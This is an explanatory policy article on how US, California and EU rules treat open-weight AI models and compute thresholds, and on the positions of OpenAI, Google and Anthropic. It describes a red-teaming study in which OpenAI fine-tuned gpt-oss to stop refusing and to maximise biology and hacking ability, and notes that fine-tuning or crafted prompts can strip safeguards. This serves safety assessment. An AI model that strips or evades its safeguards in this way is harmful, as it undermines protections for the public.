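# OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on open-weight release and compute-based triggers

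## Open-weight models, training compute and the rules that use 10^26 FLOP

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI models and sell access to them while keeping the models on servers they control. Other developers, including Meta and several Chinese companies, publish models for anyone to download. Since 2023 governments have tried to decide what developers must do before releasing a powerful model in either way, and all three companies have argued for their own views. People in this debate often conflate three questions: who must test a model for dangerous abilities, who may publish one, and what measure determines which models the rules cover. US lawmakers have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training.

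### What publishing the weights allows

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, so whoever has them can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code, data or licence is open. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's product or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

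A developer that offers a model through an API receives users' requests, so it can filter them, drop a customer, add a safeguard quickly or switch the model off. The US government has already used this control, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such an order could not have recalled weights that were already public.

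The fullest official account of what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Users can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital can work on patient records without sending them to anyone, but the developer cannot watch for misuse. Users can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on data they choose, which takes far less money and skill than training a new one. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new language, but it can also undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and whoever does this can share the altered copy.

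A developer cannot take back model weights after releasing them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the files, but people who have downloaded them can share them by other routes. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. NTIA suggested, however, that a model's size affects how well takedown requests work, since the largest models tend to run in commercial data centres. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still have some effect after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

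Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed, because users find prompts that get round them and some companies let customers fine-tune through the API. NTIA therefore counted only marginal risks, those that open weights increase beyond the level posed by closed models, by ordinary technology such as search engines, and by weights already in circulation.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: a single step such as one addition or one multiplication. For ordinary language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

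training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from the work each weight causes for each token. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much again, so four more operations. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights on any given token, and for those the formula needs the smaller, active number.)

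Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of 10^26. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

A compute trigger is a rule that applies once training compute passes a set number. It appeals to lawmakers mostly because a developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, and so knows roughly how much compute the run will use. A duty to guard the weights during training needs a trigger that works by then, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Compute also loosely tracks capability. NTIA called it a rough estimate that can serve as a first step in picking out models for closer scrutiny. The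 main alternative is a capability threshold, which applies once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Google DeepMind prefers this approach because it considers compute a poor measure of risk.

### Executive Order 14110 and the NTIA inquiry

None of the rules that follow forbids publishing weights as such, though some come much closer than others. Meyers was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (November 2026) what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

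President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy. It used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to require companies to report to the government. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Companies above the threshold had to disclose their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until official guidance on red-team tests was issued, companies had to report the results of whatever tests they had chosen to run on matters such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. The order did not require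 models to pass these tests, so a company that had reported could publish the model's weights.

Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about twelve days. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

The order called only for a study of open weights. NTIA began it with a request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26, 2024, and gave the public a month to answer nine groups of questions. These included how to define "open", how soon after a closed model an open one of similar performance tends to appear, whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already public and at what cost, and whether the government should support or restrict their availability. In question 8b, NTIA asked whether 10^26 was a useful threshold in the long term, particularly for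 the risks of open weights. It received 332 comments, including one from OpenAI.

In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government instead gather evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance for each risk, and keep the option of restricting a future class of models. NTIA also wanted criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are released, and audits of the leading closed models, because open models tend to reach similar abilities within months or years. On the 10^26 FLOP threshold, it said that any single number goes out of date and needs to be used with other measures.

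NTIA acknowledged that proof that a model's weights should have stayed private might arrive only after publication, which can't be reversed. Its solution is to monitor closed models. This works only while closed models are ahead of open ones by more time than a government needs to act, a margin the report calls the "policymaking runway". In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), which is less time than most legislatures need to act.

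### SB 1047

California came closer to regulating release itself. At the end of August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a "covered model", one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.

Before training, the developer had to secure the model against intruders, build the means to shut it down, and adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for preventing catastrophic harm that included a testing procedure. It had to publish the plan, with redactions, and follow it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Critical harms included cyberattacks on critical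 infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill included a version of marginal risk, because it did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

The bill would have barred a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This applied to both API access and published weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier draft, denied that the bill banned AI above a compute threshold. The final text supports this, since it allowed a model above the threshold to be released in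 either form if the risk was acceptable. But the developer also had to consider the risk from modified copies, expressly including those with safeguards removed. A company can cite its monitoring and its power to cut users off to justify API access, but not to justify publishing weights. For a dangerous enough model, the clause would probably have prevented open release while still allowing closed release.

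The shutdown duty in the enrolled bill did not cover copies of a model on other people's machines. If it had, no developer could have published weights and complied. In the June draft, the definition of a full shutdown included "a covered model" without qualification, although the committee read it as covering only models that developers themselves controlled. The enrolled bill added the words "controlled by a developer".

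The bill set a second threshold for fine-tuned models. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties. If the fine-tuning used less compute, the result was a derivative, and the original developer still had to take reasonable care that it did no critical harm. Read literally, however, the definition includes only fine-tuned derivatives that cost more than $10 million to make, so a cheap fine-tune, which can be enough to remove safeguards, seems to be neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The original developer's testing procedure still had to address such modifications.

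California's Attorney General could sue over a violation and seek an injunction. Civil penalties for developers' safety failures could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but only where there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. While the bill was in progress, Anthropic pushed for changes to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties for inadequate safety measures before any harm occurs.

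Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to its trigger. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols, but he did not mention open weights.

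### SB 53 and the EU AI Act

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold Newsom had criticised but changed how demanding the attached duties were. The threshold counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute.

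Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, covering such things as intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise the resulting assessments for each new frontier model. The law leaves the content of the framework to the company. Before passing the law, the legislature dropped a planned requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

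SB 53 treats open release as a form of deployment, since "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying". A company that publishes the weights of a frontier model must therefore complete the same paperwork as one that offers it through an API, and the law doesn't let the state stop either kind of release. The California Legislature partly conceded Newsom's point about small models, accepting in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's technology department must advise each year on whether to update the definitions. Congress could override the law. The Trump administration proposed federal preemption of state AI laws in March 2026, but the proposal had not become law by that June, according to SecureWorld's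 *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, a tenth of 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the EU threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers of models in this category must test them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they carry systemic risk. A developer may still publish the weights of such a model after doing the tests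 required of all models in the category. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later. Those powers include asking a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have already been published, this could do little more than stop further official downloads.

### The federal review of 2026

The US government has meanwhile moved away from compute thresholds. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding what counts as a "covered frontier model". According to the order's text in the Federal Register, that decision is based on classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, so the threshold is one of capability. Developers may then give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted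 partners receive it. The scheme is voluntary and does not require a license, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a developer can decline to take part and still release the model.

Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the review guidelines exempt open-weight models from US companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If the report is right, the federal government gets an early look at closed models, which their developers could still withdraw after release, but not at American open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released.

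## OpenAI: test costly models before release, and leave the rules to the federal government

In March 2024 OpenAI told NTIA that developers should test the most expensive models before releasing them in any form. Five months later it told California that the federal government, rather than states, should write the rules for such models. It published two open-weight models in 2025, and in November 2026 it proposed shared limits on how capable frontier models may become.

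### The comment to NTIA

OpenAI (2024) answered NTIA's request on March 27, 2024, and began with its own history. In 2019 it built GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and worried that people might use it for things like phishing emails. It published a small version first and larger ones later, and when it saw no significant misuse it published the full weights. A year later it built GPT-3, which was much more capable, and sold access through an API instead of publishing the weights. It said at the time that the income would help pay for research and that an API would let it respond to harmful uses nobody had foreseen.

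OpenAI's best evidence for the second reason came from a recent operation with Microsoft, in which the two companies found and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the groups had had the weights, they could have used the models without going through OpenAI, though the example doesn't show how much the models had helped them. OpenAI still wanted the American AI industry to have both open-weight releases and releases that keep the weights private. It credited open weights with helping academics study the insides of models and letting people run and adapt them locally.

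NTIA had asked whether 10^26 operations was a useful threshold. OpenAI did not discuss that number and proposed a threshold based on cost. If a model takes "on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars or more" to create, OpenAI argued, the developer should assess whether it could cause a catastrophe and, if the risk is high, put safeguards in place before release. This applies whether the model is offered through an API or its weights are published. OpenAI thought nobody should expect such an assessment for cheaper models. The most expensive models are likely to be the most capable, and testing adds little to their total cost. For a small developer, the same tests could take up much of the budget, and on the evidence of early 2024 its models seemed much less likely to be dangerous.

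Crossing the cost line therefore triggers an assessment, and whether a release goes ahead depends on what the tests find. OpenAI did not ask the government to bar developers from publishing the weights of models above the line. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating a model's dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a release needs, worked similarly. In 2024 it had four risk levels, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI promised not to deploy a model rated High or Critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium.

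Open weights make the assessment harder. Testers have to consider what a malicious user could turn the model into, so OpenAI said they should try a reasonable range of modifications, including fine-tuning. They also can't rely on safeguards that users can remove. OpenAI thought this mattered little in 2024, since it did not rate even its best models as especially risky. For a future model with severe risks, it suggested that a safer open release might depend on making the outside world harder to harm. Operators of power grids and other infrastructure could get early access to the model to improve their defences, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders better. The developer could warn these groups and limit the model to an API for a while, much as security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until there is a patch.

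The analogy is imperfect because a software company can often patch a flaw in weeks, whereas better public health systems take years and depend on governments. OpenAI did not say who should decide when society was ready, or what should happen if another developer published a similar model first. But it argued that preparing society was necessary anyway, because today's frontier capabilities would eventually spread widely.

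### The letter against SB 1047

SB 1047 would have turned something close to this advice into law. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Senator Wiener on August 21, 2024, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

Kwon mainly argued that regulation should be left to the federal government, because chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security and federal agencies have the expertise. He wrote that California would weaken the federal effort if it competed for the few people who understand these risks. He also warned that the country could end up with a patchwork of state laws and that engineers and companies could leave California, and he cited members of the state's congressional delegation who opposed the bill. In his view, states could still legislate on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

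Kwon did not object to the compute threshold. His letter does not mention 10^26 operations or the $100 million cost test, and he praised Biden's executive order, which used the same 10^26 figure. He also did not discuss the unreasonable-risk clause, which could have prevented some open releases. In his only sentence on open release, he wrote that balancing open and closed models involves trade-offs, linked to export controls and investment rules, that federal authorities are best placed to manage. OpenAI was arguing that the federal government should decide who may publish weights, but it did not say what the rules should be.

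According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is slightly too strong, because Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, though not to what the protocols would contain. Wiener said he too would prefer Congress to act but doubted that it would. He answered the concern about companies leaving California by pointing out that the bill covered developers doing business there, wherever they were based.

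Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, also criticised the company's position in a letter covered by DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). They said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, and that Altman, its chief executive, had called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. They saw no reason to wait for Congress, which could later override California's law by passing its own. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position.

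The argument about expertise has some merit. Federal agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons that a new state board would lack, and the 2026 federal review goes through the National Security Agency. But of the three bills in Congress that OpenAI said deserved support, one backed the federal AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research computing and one funded AI education. Going by Kwon's descriptions, none would have required developers to test anything. More than two years later the federal review is still voluntary, so in practice, opposing SB 1047 on these grounds meant having no binding test for some time.

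### gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had planned to release them in July, but on July 11 Altman announced a delay for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, noting that OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once they were released.

The larger model has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. Both have an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell them. The larger model runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model scores close to o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI was selling at the time, on reasoning tests.

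OpenAI also followed its own recommendation to NTIA and tried to make the model dangerous before releasing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They call it malicious fine-tuning; others call it adversarial fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods and first trained the larger model to stop refusing requests. It then complied with almost every unsafe request and remained about as capable as before. Next, they trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

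They compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. In biology, a High rating means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The extra training improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it got better at using a web browser. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below it on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. On most tests, at least one existing open model already scored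 at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology, without advancing the frontier much.

The training made little difference to hacking ability. The team tested it with 264 puzzles from security competitions, and any improvement on the hardest ones was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, failed every time unless it got hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a good approach too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional-level ones. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but an intruder in a live system would risk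 being noticed.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. A fine-tuned DeepSeek might have closed the gap. For the comparison with o3, the team used a version trained not to refuse, as a stand-in for what a determined user might get out of the closed model. Equal scores mean the two models are about equally capable, but the open one may still be riskier, because anyone misusing o3 has to go through OpenAI's service, where OpenAI can notice and cut them off, as it had told NTIA it did with the hacking groups. The comparison with o3 does support the claim that gpt-oss was below High, provided OpenAI had rated o3 correctly.

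The paper lists other weaknesses. The training data was small, the tools were simple, and most tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The team also did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which an attacker could do. But the filtering may have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Finally, the study estimates what an attacker could do with the methods of 2025, but the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods.

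Three outside groups reviewed the approach before release, and OpenAI adopted many, but not all, of their recommendations. OpenAI kept the fine-tuned weights private, so outsiders can repeat the method but cannot check those models.

Wallace and colleagues also recommend judging releases by both absolute and marginal risk. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass a marginal-risk test, but the small increases can still add up to High or Critical risk.

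### The training compute of gpt-oss

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the technical document published with the weights, reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour of work by one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, and 40 percent is a reasonable guess for a well-run one. This gives:

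2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is under a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold and about a thirtieth of 10^26. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s do twice as fast, the estimate would be 6 × 10^24. The card gives the figure in its account of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, so it may not include the later reinforcement learning.

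The chips probably ran well below the guessed 40 percent, though, as they often do for models that use only a few of their parameters at a time. By the formula of six operations per active parameter per token, 3 × 10^24 FLOP would mean that the model was trained on almost 100 trillion tokens, over six times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The chips would have had to run at 13 times their top 16-bit speed to reach 10^26 FLOP in the same number of hours, so gpt-oss is far below the American threshold whatever speed we assume they ran at.

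The cost is just as far below OpenAI's own threshold of "hundreds of millions of dollars". At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, a typical rental price in 2025, the training run cost about $4 million to $6 million. This estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and the stronger models whose techniques OpenAI drew on, and the 2024 comment did not specify whether the threshold included such costs. If it counted only the training run, the policy OpenAI recommended to NTIA would not have called for testing gpt-oss for catastrophic risks.

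OpenAI tested it anyway, and Wallace and colleagues gave a reason why other developers might have to do the same. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, "even small-scale open-source models" might reach High. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument the year before that cheap models were so unlikely to be dangerous that their developers need not check.

### After gpt-oss

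In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two fine-tuned versions of the same models that sort content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI has kept its most capable models closed. In its autumn 2026 announcements, it offered the GPT-6 family through ChatGPT and the API.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, a member of that family, had become the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which shows how far the frontier has moved from gpt-oss. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company had told NTIA that it would not even train a Critical model unless safeguards could reduce the risk to Medium. Whether OpenAI has broken that promise depends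 on how good the safeguards are, because the 2026 rating describes what the model can do, while the 2024 promise was about the risk that remained after safeguards. If OpenAI published Astra's weights, users could remove many of those safeguards.

### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another way to decide when developers should stop and check. It would measure a model by how well it predicts text. For each token in a passage, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average, over N tokens, of how surprised it was by the token that actually came:

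log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor scores 0. A score of 0.69 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the case for this measure on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

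Pachocki made these suggestions in his own name. OpenAI took up the general idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company itself. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with developers showing that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

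The proposal concerns the development of frontier models, not open weights specifically. A lab at the limit would have to hold back whether it planned to sell access to the model or publish it. The proposal does not change who may publish models below the limit.

Perplexity has an advantage over a compute trigger because it measures what the computing has achieved. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the scores OpenAI released for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If developers are getting more out of each operation, a fixed FLOP threshold will let through stronger and stronger models. A commenter from METR, the research organisation that published the analysis,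 wrote in a personal post that perplexity seemed a better basis for pacing than "just compute", because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from efficiency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

But the score covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. A perplexity limit would have missed most of that progress. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

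Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This spreads the total surprise in a passage over more tokens, which lowers the average per token and makes Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit. If two equally good models each have a total surprise of 1,000 on the same page, one that splits the page into 1,300 tokens scores 0.77, while one that splits it into 1,700 scores 0.59. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but the companies would still need to agree on a common text.

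Anthropic answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own pretraining curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. The third drawback is the biggest problem for OpenAI's plan, because a lab that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning while its perplexity score stayed the same.

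## Google DeepMind: judge capabilities, with compute as a supplement

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds both the closed Gemini models and the open-weight Gemma models. Google answered NTIA on March 27, 2024, the same day as OpenAI. In its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), the company expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish by default. It wanted to identify them by testing what they can do, rather than by their cost or training compute.

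### The comment to NTIA

Google asked NTIA to think of openness as a range. At one end, only the developer can use the model, as with DeepMind's Gopher. The next step is access through an API, followed by sharing the weights with vetted researchers, as Meta first did with its OPT models. Llama 2 and Gemma are more open, since anyone who accepts a licence can download the weights. At the far end, the developer also publishes the code, and sometimes the training data, without restrictions. A developer worried about a model therefore has several options short of publishing it.

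Google listed six ways publishing weights adds risk. Three are familiar: nobody can recall the weights, the developer loses central controls, and malicious users can fine-tune the model whatever its licence says. The other three get less attention. First, someone can tamper with an open model so that it runs malicious code on the computer of whoever downloads it, and flaws can spread to fine-tuned copies. Second, some abilities are discovered only after wide use, so a developer may publish a model wrongly believing that it adds little risk. Third, developers who each assess only their own release can miss the risks of combining several models.

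Google still thought the benefits of many open models significantly outweighed the risks. It told NTIA not to base policy on the fear that criminals might use a language model as a search engine, because criminals have had search engines for decades. But it held its own open models to "a higher bar" than its closed ones, since it could do less to limit their misuse after release.

For future models with dangerous capabilities, such as speeding up the development of hacking tools, Google recommended a "strong presumption against making their weights openly available". Google did not say what evidence would overturn this presumption or whether the law should enforce it. It wanted governments and civil society to help set the thresholds, and saw a crucial role for the US government on chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

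Google also suggested a guideline that developers considering publishing the weights of their most capable models first offer them through an API "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents". It did not say how long the period should be. The delay would give unexpected abilities time to appear while the developer could still switch the model off. But a model behind an API has its safeguards on and its users monitored, so a clean record there is weaker evidence about what people will do once they can train the refusals away.

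### Google's objections to compute

Like OpenAI, Google did not discuss the 10^26 figure. It wrote that for frontier models "broad capability-based thresholds may be appropriate, potentially supplemented by narrow compute-based assessments". Crossing a capability threshold would trigger more testing, tighter security or other measures aimed at the specific threat. Google did not define "narrow", but the most natural reading is that a high compute figure could prompt a closer look at a frontier model but would not determine what the developer may do with the model.

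In a footnote to the sentence, Google warned the Commerce Department against restricting releases before anyone has better definitions, and particularly against relying on "compute power rather than capabilities". In the meantime, Google wanted developers to weigh the risks and benefits themselves. That is hard to reconcile with its view elsewhere in the comment that labs should not set the thresholds alone.

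Google had two main reasons for distrusting compute. One was that a small specialised model may be riskier in its own field than a large general one. Biden's executive order had already partly accounted for this by setting a lower threshold for biological models, and Newsom later made a similar point in his veto.

The other was that people keep improving models after training. Google cited Davidson and colleagues (2023), who surveyed published techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompting and giving a model tools. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same benchmark improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

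A technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute would make a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, which is over the American threshold. If the fine-tuning added 1 percent to that model's compute, the recorded total would rise only to 3.03 × 10^25, so counting later training, as SB 53 does, would hardly help. However, the survey's figures come from benchmarks that suit each technique, so the gain on a dangerous task could be much smaller.

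The same finding also complicates capability thresholds. A test before release measures the model with the techniques available then, and Google admitted that the risks could look quite different a year later. The developer of a closed model can test it again and withdraw it if necessary. Public weights can't be withdrawn, so the first test has to leave enough margin for improvements nobody has invented yet.

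### The compute of open-weight models

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI models. It estimates their training compute and combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eight points on the index is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
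| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4 with roughly 1/86 of the compute. Even if the Grok 4 estimate is five times too high, the difference is still about seventeenfold. Some of this difference reflects the six months between the two models, when developers learned to get more out of each operation. But GPT-5 came out only a month after Grok 4 and scored at least as well with about an eighth of the compute, if both estimates are roughly right.

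All three open-weight models in the table fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and far below 10^26. GPT-4 is above the EU threshold but scores 22 points lower than Kimi K2.5. Llama 3.1 405B was the largest model with public weights on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, as of about mid-2025.

Open models have since grown. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. By the usual formula, its training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on, and 10^26 after 160 trillion. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly what Epoch's estimate implies for Kimi K2.5, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. So K3 probably falls under the EU's rule but not under one with a 10^26 threshold.

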